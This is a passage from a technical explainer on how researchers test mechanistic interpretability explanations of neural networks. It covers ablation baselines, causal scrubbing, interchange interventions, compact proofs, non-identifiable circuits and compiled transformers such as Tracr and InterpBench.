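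The choice of replacement activations can determine a model's score even when every activation is replaced. Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced every activation with an average, the model was right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was right 0% of the time, because those activations encoded a wrong answer.

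### Activations that never occur in normal use

Ablation can also put the network into a state that no input would produce. In the nine-weight network from the first section, neuron B is active only when y is positive, and neuron C is active only when y is negative. If y is 2 half the time and −2 the other half, each neuron has an average activation of 1. An analyst who replaces both activations with their averages sets B = 1 and C = 1, although no value of y makes both neurons active.

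This does no harm here, because the output adds the two contributions and they cancel. In a deeper network, later neurons would receive a combination that never occurred in training. A fall in performance might then mean that the ablated parts matter, or only that the later layers respond badly to strange inputs. Using activations from real inputs solves part of the problem. Taking B from a run with y = 2 and C from a run with y = −2 gives each neuron an ordinary value, but the two values still could never occur together.

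### Comparing a circuit with random ones

A faithfulness score of 87% is hard to judge without knowing what an arbitrary set of connections would score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They built random circuits by following random paths from the network's input to its output until each circuit had enough connections. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so it is clearly not an arbitrary selection.

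Shi and colleagues also designed three stricter tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full network should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the score of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full network's score.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a random connection that the researchers added as padding.

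These tests covered six known circuits. Two are from compiled networks, in which a program generated the weights from a known algorithm. The others include the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation, and the greater-than circuit, which completes a range of years.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
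| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 small, while the induction and docstring circuits come from much smaller transformers. The failures on minimality were large. The team could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit, without making either circuit less faithful.

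A pass means only that the test found no clear violation, so passing is easier when there is too little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. The equivalence test also ignores how large the differences between the circuit and the full model are, so a circuit could pass even if it were far too confident on half of the prompts and not nearly confident enough on the other half.

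The team also tested removing the circuit by replacing its activations with those from contrast prompts. For the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, this surprisingly did more damage than replacing the entire model's activations in the same way. The effect disappeared when the team replaced activations with zeros instead. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge whether the circuit is right.

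### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

The ablation tests described so far check only which parts belong to the circuit. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a test that also checks what each part is supposed to do. If a component only detects whether a number is above 3, replacing its activation for 5 with its activation for 8 should not make the network perform worse. The method makes all the swaps that the explanation permits at once and measures how much the network's performance drops.

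Here is an example adapted from the post. A network receives three numbers, p, q and r, and reports whether p or q is above 3. The analyst believes that component P checks p, component Q checks q, and a later component combines the two results. A further component, R, is supposed to be irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the right answer is "yes", and the test could go like this:

1. The combining component should hold "yes". Pick another input at random for which it should also hold "yes", such as (8, 0, 4).
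2. On that input, P should hold "yes" and Q should hold "no". Pick a new input for each that gives the same result, such as (4, 9, 1) for P and (7, 2, 6) for Q.
3. P should depend only on p. Keep p = 4, and take the q and r that P receives from a random input. Treat Q the same way, keeping q = 2.
4. Run R on a random input.
5. Let the network finish its computation from these activations, and compare its answer with "yes".

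If the explanation is right, the answer is still "yes", although hardly anything remains of the original input. If P in fact checks whether p is above 5, it responds to the 4 with "no", and the network gives the wrong answer. Over many inputs, such mistakes raise the loss. Redwood Research reports the result as

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

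where $L_{\text{original}}$ is the network's normal loss and $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss with the swaps. $L_{\text{random}}$ is a baseline in which the activations under study come from unrelated inputs.

Redwood first applied the test to a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 brackets is balanced. The team believed that two heads check whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds, and that another head checks that no closing bracket comes too early. This outline recovered 93% of the loss. When the team also specified how the heads get this information, the score fell to 72%. The complete explanation allowed so many swaps that a single run could combine activations from 51 different inputs.

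An earlier version of the outline omitted the check for an opening bracket at the start, yet it still recovered 88%. Most strings that pass one version of the check also pass the other, so the swaps rarely exposed the mistake. The team could not have known from the score alone that something specific was missing.

It is also hard to say whether 72% is good. It corresponds to a loss of 1.22, compared with 4.30 for the random baseline and almost zero for the original network. A rule that ignores the string and always gives "balanced" its true frequency of 26% has a loss of only 0.57. The researchers still thought the explanation had captured something, because the network's predictions are so confident that each mistake adds a lot to the loss.

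The standard account of an induction head did much worse. In that account, the head's queries and values come directly from the tokens, and its keys, which it matches against the queries to decide where to read, come from a previous-token head. Redwood tested this on two induction heads in a two-layer model (*causal scrubbing results on induction heads*). Scrubbing only the values recovered 90% of the loss, only the keys 79%, and only the queries 51%. Scrubbing all three together recovered 35%.

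The team then revised the account. Including the average effect of the other first-layer heads raised the score to 62%, and letting the induction heads match the last three tokens instead of one raised it to 76%. Some first-layer heads read from earlier copies of the current token. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head unscrubbed raised the score to 91%, but this version didn't explain how those heads work. A more specific version treated the copy-reading heads as if they always read from the current token, and scored 86%.

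So a vague explanation can score high, just as an accurate one can. For example, if an analyst claims that everything matters, the explanation permits no swaps and recovers 100% of the loss.

### Errors that cancel

Causal scrubbing can also give a perfect score to a specific explanation that is false. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) has an example with a program that adds up a list of numbers but always gives a total that is too high by 2. The last number in the list is either 1 or −1, with equal probability. The false explanation is that the program ignores the last number, which would permit an analyst to swap it freely:

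| True last number | Number after the swap | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 |

The average error is still 2 after the swaps, so the false explanation recovers 100% of the loss. Half of the answers have changed, but the improvements offset the increases in error. This can happen only because the program was already making mistakes that a swap could correct. Looking at each answer separately would reveal the problem. In this case, the average squared error would also reveal it, because it rises from 4 to 6.

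Redwood describes two ways similar cancellation can occur in trained networks. A network may have parts that suppress a rule of thumb when it doesn't apply, like the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit. On prompts where the rule does apply, those parts only worsen performance, so an analyst who leaves them out may overestimate how much of the behaviour the rule explains. The swaps can also break a correlation between two activations that normally adds noise to the output, in which case the scrubbed network performs better for a reason unrelated to the explanation.

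The test is also limited to swaps for which the data contains a suitable input, and a detailed explanation may require a combination of properties that occurs in only one text. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test can't distinguish a component that detects one from a component that detects the other.

Researchers disagreed about how much a low score should count against an explanation. One commenter on Redwood's post worried that the standard for calling something a genuine circuit was too high. A reply to *Practical Pitfalls* rejected this because an analyst who claims two activations are interchangeable has already predicted that exchanging them will do no harm. By the same reasoning, passing the test proves little, because "False hypotheses can make true predictions".

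A few months after the method was published, one of its developers wrote that it was unclear whether scores like 20% or 50% meant that an explanation was mostly right or basically wrong. The researcher suggested judging explanations by how useful they are, for instance whether they help someone construct inputs that fool the network. Redwood stopped working on interpretability soon after, partly because its own explanations had scored poorly. Others have had more success using the method on small models, including networks that do modular addition.

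### Changing a value and predicting the new answer

Causal scrubbing mostly checks that permitted swaps don't change the answer, whereas an interchange intervention is meant to change it. The analyst copies an activation from one run into another, makes the same change to the matching variable in the recovered algorithm, and checks whether the network and the algorithm now give the same new answer. If they always do, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description in which causes have the same effects.

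This test can distinguish between the two explanations of the nine-weight network. The network may take y and add any amount by which x exceeds y, or it may take the average of x and y and add half the gap between them.

If we run the network on x = 3 and y = −2 but replace neuron A's activation of 5 with 1, its activation for x = 1 and y = 0, the output changes from 3 to −1. Under the excess algorithm, A holds the excess, so the output should be −2 + 1 = −1, which is correct. A supporter of the averaging algorithm might say that A holds half the gap. The gap for x = 1 and y = 0 is 1, so the output should be the original average plus half of 1, which is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but the network outputs −1.

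The supporter could still reply that some other combination of neurons holds half the gap, and the analyst would then have to test that combination too. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls it a clear limitation of the early methods that analysts had to guess which parts of the network correspond to which variables, and could miss a real structure if they guessed wrong.

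Newer methods search for the correspondence automatically. Stanford NLP Group's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* applies one to the language model Alpaca, on the task of deciding whether an amount lies between two prices. The researchers wrote down four algorithms that solve the task perfectly. An algorithm could, for example, check the two limits separately or measure how far the amount is from the middle of the range. To learn which algorithm Alpaca follows, they trained a search to find each one's intermediate variables in Alpaca's activations, at several layers and tokens. They then compared how often interchange interventions on new examples gave the answer each algorithm predicted.

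The new examples guard against a match that works only for the prompts used in the search, but the search may still find a way of controlling the answer that the network never uses by itself. The search keeps whatever works when someone inserts values from outside, and those insertions can again create activations that never occur in normal use. The comparison also covers only the algorithms that someone thought of, so the best of the four may still be wrong.

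### Proving a minimum accuracy

Proofs like those of Wu and colleagues for permutation networks don't require choosing replacement values, because they assume the worst case for everything the explanation doesn't cover. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network had one attention head and no feed-forward neurons.

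In the recovered algorithm, the head attends most to the largest number and copies it. Increasing a number by one multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 40 and 39 and the others are much smaller, 40 gets roughly 77% of the attention.

Running the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs would prove how accurate it is without requiring any understanding of how it works. An explanation should make the proof shorter. Gross and colleagues first used only the fact that the network's output is a sum of separate contributions. This let them show that if the network is right on certain simpler inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, it is also right on more complicated inputs made from the same numbers. Much shorter proofs also had to use the team's finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

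| Proof | Calculations needed | Average accuracy guaranteed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the rule about attention | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The shortest proofs guarantee less because the explanation is only approximately true. Attention depends slightly on things other than size, and the proof has to assume that these small effects always combine in the most harmful way. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be better for networks whose attention followed the rule more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents the method as a way to grade an explanation from any source, using the guarantee to measure the explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof to measure its simplicity.

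A guarantee of 95.3% is much stronger evidence than a faithfulness score of 95.3%, because no choice of prompts or ablations can have inflated it. But it guarantees the network's accuracy. The proof shows that the facts it uses are true of the weights, and doesn't rule out a different description that would support an equally good proof.

A poor guarantee is harder to interpret, because the cause may be a weak proof method rather than a poor understanding of the network. Without their improved way of bounding a sum whose terms depend on the same number, Gross and colleagues' guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9%, though the networks and the team's understanding of them were the same. Small errors also multiply. When the team simplified the embedding and the two matrices that determine attention separately, each simplification was close to the truth, but the worst possible combination of the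 errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. The researchers suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, the method would be hard to extend to language models, even with good explanations of them.

### Evidence without an answer key

Researchers can choose among so many tests and settings that their results may not be comparable. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field, found that most studies used their own evaluations, which made progress difficult to measure. In 2025, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues responded with the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which runs competing methods on the same four tasks and five models. One part scores methods for finding the components and connections that matter for a task. The other scores methods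 for locating a given variable of a known high-level algorithm in the model's activations. In this second part, a supervised search for the variable did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons.

A shared benchmark removes the differences between analysts' choices, but it still scores a method by whether interventions on the parts it selects have the expected effects. Ablation, causal scrubbing and interchange interventions likewise measure how well an explanation agrees with the network's behaviour under the interventions someone chose. The proofs replace chosen interventions with a worst case, but they also measure performance. None of these tests compares the explanation with the algorithm the network actually runs, because nobody knows that algorithm for an ordinary trained network.

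One reply is that no science has a known right answer to check its results against. Biologists have no blueprint of a cell, but they learn how it works by disturbing it and checking predictions. Interpretability researchers have it easier in some ways because they can read every weight, repeat a run exactly and change a single activation. Redwood similarly says that researchers will have to accept arguments that later arguments might overturn.

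Explanations of trained networks can be tested by intervening on the network. If an explanation correctly predicts the results of many varied interventions, and its rivals don't, that is a good reason to prefer it. But other sciences also check their instruments on known cases. A laboratory tries out a new blood test on samples whose contents it already knows, to learn how often the test is wrong. Interpretability researchers have done much less of this. *Practical Pitfalls* includes one such check, on a program that adds four digits in a fixed order. Causal scrubbing gave the correct explanation a loss of zero, and explanations with more of the order wrong generally got worse scores. But the program with the constant error of 2 showed that a false explanation could score 100%. Nobody knows how often that happens in a trained language model.

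## Why several algorithms can pass the same tests

XOR ("exclusive or") takes two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Two different procedures can compute it. The *overlap* procedure checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and returns 1 if only the first check is true. The *one-sided* procedure checks whether only x is 1 and whether only y is 1, and returns 1 if either check is true.

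A network with three ReLU neurons can compute XOR:

$$u = \text{ReLU}(x), \quad v = \text{ReLU}(y), \quad w = \text{ReLU}(x+y-1), \quad \text{output} = u + v - 2w.$$

Any output above 0.5 counts as 1.

| x | y | u | v | w | u − w | v − w | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
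| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Together, u and v can be read as holding "at least one", and w as holding "both", which supports the overlap procedure. But the output also equals (u − w) + (v − w), and the table shows that u − w is 1 when only x is 1 and v − w is 1 when only y is 1, which supports the one-sided procedure.

Interchange interventions, which copy a variable from another run and check the new answer, can't distinguish the two procedures, because each passes every such test for every pair of inputs. For example, we can run the network on x = 1, y = 1 and copy a variable from the run on x = 1, y = 0. Under the overlap procedure, changing "both" to "no" should change the answer to 1. Setting w to 0 gives an output of 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, which counts as 1. Under the one-sided procedure, changing "only x" to "yes" should also change the answer to 1. To raise u − w to 1 without changing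 v − w or w, we set u to 2, which gives an output of 2 + 1 − 2 = 1.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations pass the field's tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is small enough for an exhaustive search, and searched in two ways:

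- **Circuit first.** Try every part of the network by itself and keep those that still compute XOR. Then label each neuron with a logic gate, such as AND, if a dividing line between low and high activations makes the neuron match that gate.
- **Algorithm first.** Write down a formula for XOR, assign its intermediate steps to groups of neurons in every possible way, and keep the assignments that pass every interchange intervention.

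The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits averaging about 536 sets of labels each, or roughly 45,500 explanations. The algorithm-first search tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect assignments, including some for each. Researchers call an explanation non-identifiable when a set of tests fails to single it out.

One reason for the large numbers is that a neuron can have more than two levels of activation. In another XOR network that the team describes, one neuron is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when one is, and highest when neither is. The neuron computes "not both" if an analyst counts the upper two levels as on, and "neither" if only the highest counts. A second neuron has the same three levels, so an analyst can read either neuron as "not both" and the other as "neither".

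These counts exaggerate how many different algorithms there are. In that network, four of 56 formulas passed every intervention. One is "not both, and at least one". Another is "not (both or neither)", an equivalent formula that uses the same neurons with "yes" and "no" exchanged. The other two add a redundant check. The interventions therefore left essentially one procedure, but they didn't fix its location, because either of two neurons could hold "at least one". The sets of gate labels differ more, but the labelling test uses only ordinary inputs and never changes an activation. The network with u, v and w is a better example of the problem, because its two procedures have different intermediate variables and both pass the interventions.

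Larger networks had more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

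Researchers can count every explanation of a small group of neurons, but not of a whole language model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of such small groups in pretrained models from three families. Alternative circuits are common when the model's confidence in its answer is low, and less common when it is high. *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that using different examples of the same concept can also lead to a substantially different circuit.

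### A map that can match anything

The one-sided procedure depended on a map from the neurons to new quantities, u − w and v − w, which involves only subtraction. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if the map can be as complicated as the analyst likes.

In the test, an invertible function φ converts a layer's activations into an equal number of new values, and the analyst assigns some of these to a variable of the algorithm. The analyst then replaces those values with the corresponding values from another input, converts everything back with the inverse of φ, and runs the rest of the network. The score is the share of interventions after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

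Sutter and colleagues proved that a φ with a perfect score exists for any algorithm and any network under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.
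5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that the activations in any layer still identify the input. A sufficiently complicated φ can therefore act as a lookup table that identifies the input from the activations and stores the correct value of the algorithm's variable as one of the new values. After the swap, the inverse of φ can supply activations that lead to the required answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The algorithm's computation then takes place in φ, and the network only has to turn the supplied activations into an answer.

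The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. The team therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, including on networks that break the fifth assumption. One task, tested on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, was indirect object identification. The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver is the person named first or second, then outputs the other name. With non-linear maps, even untrained models with random weights scored 100% on sentences that the team hadn't used to fit the maps. A random network hasn't learned to identify indirect objects, so its score can't be evidence that it runs this algorithm.

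Those test sentences were new, but they reused names from the fitting data. When Sutter and colleagues tested the 410-million-parameter model with names that weren't in that data, the map for the untrained network failed, while the map for the trained one still scored 100%. So the untrained network's earlier perfect score probably depended on what the map had learned about particular names.

Trained maps also have limits. In a simpler task, a network takes two pairs of inputs and reports whether the pairs are either both equal or both unequal. Non-linear maps scored only about 50% for a candidate algorithm that starts by copying the first input. A map fitted to just 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples, which suggests that it had memorised them. In practice, an analyst can't match every algorithm to every network, but a high score from a flexible map is weak evidence by itself.

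### A variable that the intervention creates

Simple maps can mislead too. Researchers often look for a variable along one direction in a layer, meaning a fixed weighted sum of its activations, and patch only that sum. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the answer through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden neurons:

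$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

The neuron $h_1$ holds the input x but has no effect on the output, and $h_2$ could affect the output but is zero for every input. Only $h_3$ passes x to the output. Suppose an analyst patches the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, copying its value from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The sum $h_1 + h_2$ has to rise from 1 to 5, and the patch divides the increase equally between the two neurons. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in a normal run with x = 5. The analyst seems to have found where the network stores x, although $h_3$ hasn't changed.

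The team then searched GPT-2 small for a direction that encodes which of the two names came first in the indirect-object task. It searched the feed-forward neurons of one layer, where the original study had found no significant contribution, and the residual stream after that layer. It also repeated each patch without the part of the direction that can't affect later layers.

| Patched part | Preference for the right name removed | Answers changed |
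| --- | --- | --- |
| All neurons of the feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the feed-forward layer removed almost half of the preference, although patching the whole layer slightly increased it. Removing the part of that direction that doesn't affect the layer's output eliminated most of the effect, as expected if the patch had activated an unused pathway. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same test. Makelov and colleagues argue that the illusion is likely to be common, because at least three-quarters of the dimensions in this feed-forward layer's activations have no effect on its output.

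Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the method for finding such directions, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object that a patch that changes only 4.2% of the answers has failed to find anything, since GPT-2 small gets 91.6% of them right. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a job, so three with this effect could change the answer together. The reply also criticises their separate experiment on factual recall because they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and such a direction may only insert the second fact's answer.

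The reply's more basic objection is that the check for illusions also rejects good explanations. In the copying network, removing the disconnected part from the $h_3$ direction leaves a shorter direction, and patching along it gives 1.8 instead of 5. But Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of unit length, and rescaling the shortened direction to unit length gives 5 again. The illusory direction also gives 5 when treated this way, so in this small network the check can't distinguish the two.

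Both sides accept that the copying network has more than one description. Wu and colleagues compare it to computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the hidden layer gives the illusory direction the role of $h_3$, but reply that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the feed-forward layer with the residual stream. Whether the patch is an illusion then depends partly on whether the boundaries between a network's components reflect something about its algorithm or are just one way of dividing it up.

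### Ways to choose between explanations

One answer is to allow only simple maps. If the analyst may use whole neurons but not combinations such as u − w, only the overlap procedure passes in the XOR network. Both procedures pass if the analyst may use linear maps, which only add, subtract and rescale activations. So the result is objective once everyone agrees on which maps to permit, but it can depend on that choice.

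Some evidence suggests that linear maps are a good choice. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to run one of two algorithms for the same logic task. In the layer where the training had placed the variables, and in later layers, linear maps gave the true algorithm a perfect score and the rival about 75% in one experiment and 65% in the other. Non-linear maps gave both algorithms nearly perfect scores. But the training had placed each variable in fixed neurons, so a linear map was bound to find it. An ordinary network might store its variables in a more complicated way.

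Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that every network implements every algorithm if the maps are unrestricted. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had argued similarly about physical objects, for example that a wall could count as running a computer program. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, although small recurrent networks store some variables that way. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for non-linear storage is stronger. Linear maps can't settle this disagreement, because they would miss any variable stored non-linearly.

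Which explanation is shortest can depend on the language it is written in, so preferring the shortest doesn't always settle the choice. With AND, OR and NOT, the overlap procedure takes four operations and the one-sided procedure takes five. If "this but not that" counts as a single operation, each takes three. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. The analyst also has to decide how to weigh a short algorithm against a complicated map. *Evaluating Explanations* lists being simple, hard to vary and fruitful among the reasons for preferring one valid explanation to another. These are reasonable grounds, but two analysts can weigh them differently.

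Testing on new interventions depends much less on preference. Testing with unfamiliar names revealed the flaw in the map for the untrained Pythia model, regardless of how simple anyone judged the map to be. New kinds of intervention can also help. When two parallel pathways each do the whole task, a faithfulness test can't reveal that a circuit is only one of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that adding interventions on single components restores a unique answer in this case.

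But these tests can rule out an explanation more easily than they can distinguish between the explanations that pass. In the logic task, non-linear maps for both algorithms also passed on new examples. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also notes that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where a network represents each variable.

The analyst also has to decide which interventions count. In the XOR network, the test of the one-sided procedure set u to 2, v to 1 and w to 1. If the overlap procedure's "at least one" means that u + v is 1 or more, its predicted answer is 0, but the network outputs 1, which seems to refute the procedure. A supporter could reply that the procedure doesn't cover this case because no real input sets u to 2. But the same standard would exclude the overlap procedure's own test, which set u and v to 1 and w to 0, a combination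 that no real input produces.

The last answer is to accept several descriptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) rejects the idea that every network has one true decomposition, and argues that analysts should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand, predict and intervene for a given purpose. This works well for descriptions at different levels. For instance, the Clock and the Pizza can both be versions of one general method for modular addition. Physicists likewise use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions from different basic quantities.

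Pluralism helps less when explanations compete at the same level. Méloux and colleagues fixed both the behaviour to explain and the kind of simplification, so different purposes can't account for the conflicts they found. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices in an analysis and finds that the resulting circuits are not functionally interchangeable. An analyst can keep two descriptions if they make the same predictions about everything that matters for the purpose. But if they make different predictions about whether removing a component will change the answer, at least one is wrong about that component.

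## Building networks whose algorithm is known in advance

When several explanations of a network pass the same tests, those tests can't show which one is right. Researchers can build a network whose algorithm is known by choosing the algorithm first and making the weights from it. They can then measure how often an interpretation method recovers that algorithm and how often a false explanation passes the tests. But such networks are laborious to make, and the error rates are useful only if they also hold for trained networks.

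### From a program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 so that its operations match what a transformer can do. A RASP variable holds one value per token. An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there, as a feed-forward layer does. Two other operations, which together act as an attention head, move information between tokens. "Select" marks the positions that each position should read from, and "aggregate" averages a variable over those positions.

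One of the paper's examples, here with some variables renamed, computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x   = (tokens == "x")
so_far = select(indices, indices, <=)
share  = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

On the input "x a c x", it gives these values:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| share | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

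Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph that shows which variables depend on which.
2. List every value that each variable could take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed.
3. Translate each operation separately. Elementwise operations become feed-forward layers, and each pair of select and aggregate becomes an attention head.
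4. Assign these blocks to layers, so that the network computes every variable before it needs it.
5. Reserve separate places in the residual stream for each variable.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The counting program needs one feed-forward layer, which computes is_x, followed by one attention head, which computes share. Tracr's transformers always start with attention, so the compiled network has two attention layers and two feed-forward layers, and the first attention layer and last feed-forward layer do nothing. Its residual stream holds 14 numbers per token, of which 12 describe the input and the other two are is_x and share.

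The head's QK product, which determines where it reads from, gives a score of 100 to every selected position and 0 to the others. Softmax shares have to add up to one, so a head can't read from nothing. Tracr therefore puts a start marker before the text and gives it a score of 50, which matters only if the program selects no position at all. At the token "c", three positions score 100 and one later position scores 0, so each selected position gets a share of

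$$\frac{e^{100}}{3e^{100} + e^{50} + 1} \approx \frac{1}{3}.$$

The OV product copies is_x into the place reserved for share. Only the first of the three tokens is an "x", so the head writes 1/3.

Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper into networks, which they offered as test cases for interpretability methods. They acknowledge that these networks are artificial. Each variable keeps its own part of the residual stream through every layer, so someone can follow the algorithm just by looking at the activations. RASP also can't express a component that makes a word somewhat more likely, as the name movers in GPT-2 small do. The researchers therefore treat success on compiled networks as a "minimum bar" for a method, not as full validation.

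The team also tried to make the networks more realistic by training a projection that squeezes the residual stream into fewer numbers, with all other weights frozen. Training penalised wrong answers and any departure from the original network's layer outputs. The counting network did as well with six numbers per token as with 14. A network that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. The original has a separate place for each position that a number might move to, while the compressed network seems to store the position as a single quantity. Even this restricted training therefore changed part of the algorithm, so the source program no longer described exactly how the network worked.

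### Writing the answer keys

To estimate an error rate, researchers need many constructed networks, and someone has to write a program for each. RASP is harder to write than an ordinary language because it has no general loops or branches, so programmers must express even familiar algorithms in an unfamiliar way. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried to have language models write the programs. They chose 121 simple algorithms, such as replacing each item in a list with 0 or 1 depending on whether its position is even or odd.

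A version of GPT-4 first wrote 49 of the 121 programs correctly, and Thurnherr and Scheurer then wrote the rest by hand. They kept 20 programs as examples for the prompt and tested newer models on the other 101. GPT-4-turbo got 57 right, with up to five attempts at each. It could write 96% of the same algorithms in Python, so the algorithms were not the obstacle. Its successes were mostly short programs, so weighting each program by its number of RASP operations lowered the score to 0.29 out of 1.

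Those figures date from 2024, and newer models have surely improved on them. Language models can now write a small network's weights directly, but Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, say that no one has yet established how relevant such networks are to normally trained ones.

Checking the programs also takes work. Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote a Python version of each algorithm and compared it with the RASP program on 1,000 inputs. Tracr doesn't convert every valid program into equivalent weights, so they then ran a validator, compiled the program, and repeated the 1,000 comparisons on the transformer. Other researchers generate programs in bulk by combining RASP operations at random instead of writing each one. Thurnherr and Scheurer object that the resulting networks are often hard to decipher and don't correspond to realistic algorithms.

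### Training a network to follow a chosen circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) uses a different method to make these networks more realistic. A compiled network serves only as a teacher for a second transformer, which has more attention heads and starts with ordinary random weights. The second transformer learns to carry out the same algorithm in components that the researchers choose beforehand. Its weights end up distributed much like those of an ordinary trained network, whereas most of a compiled network's weights are zero.

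Training penalises three kinds of error. For the counting program, they would work like this:

- **Behaviour.** The network should give the right fractions on ordinary inputs.
- **Swaps inside the circuit.** Run the compiled network on "x a c x", but take is_x from a run on "a x x c". It now gives 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. The new network should give the same answer when the researchers swap the output of the feed-forward layer that they chose to hold is_x.
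- **Swaps outside the circuit.** Replacing the output of any component with no role in the algorithm should leave the answer unchanged.

An earlier method used only the first two penalties. Gupta and colleagues found that it let components outside the intended circuit take over part of the computation. They added the third penalty and trained each network until it passed every swap in a validation set, which usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor. Of the 86 networks in the collection, 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit, with a duplicate token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover.

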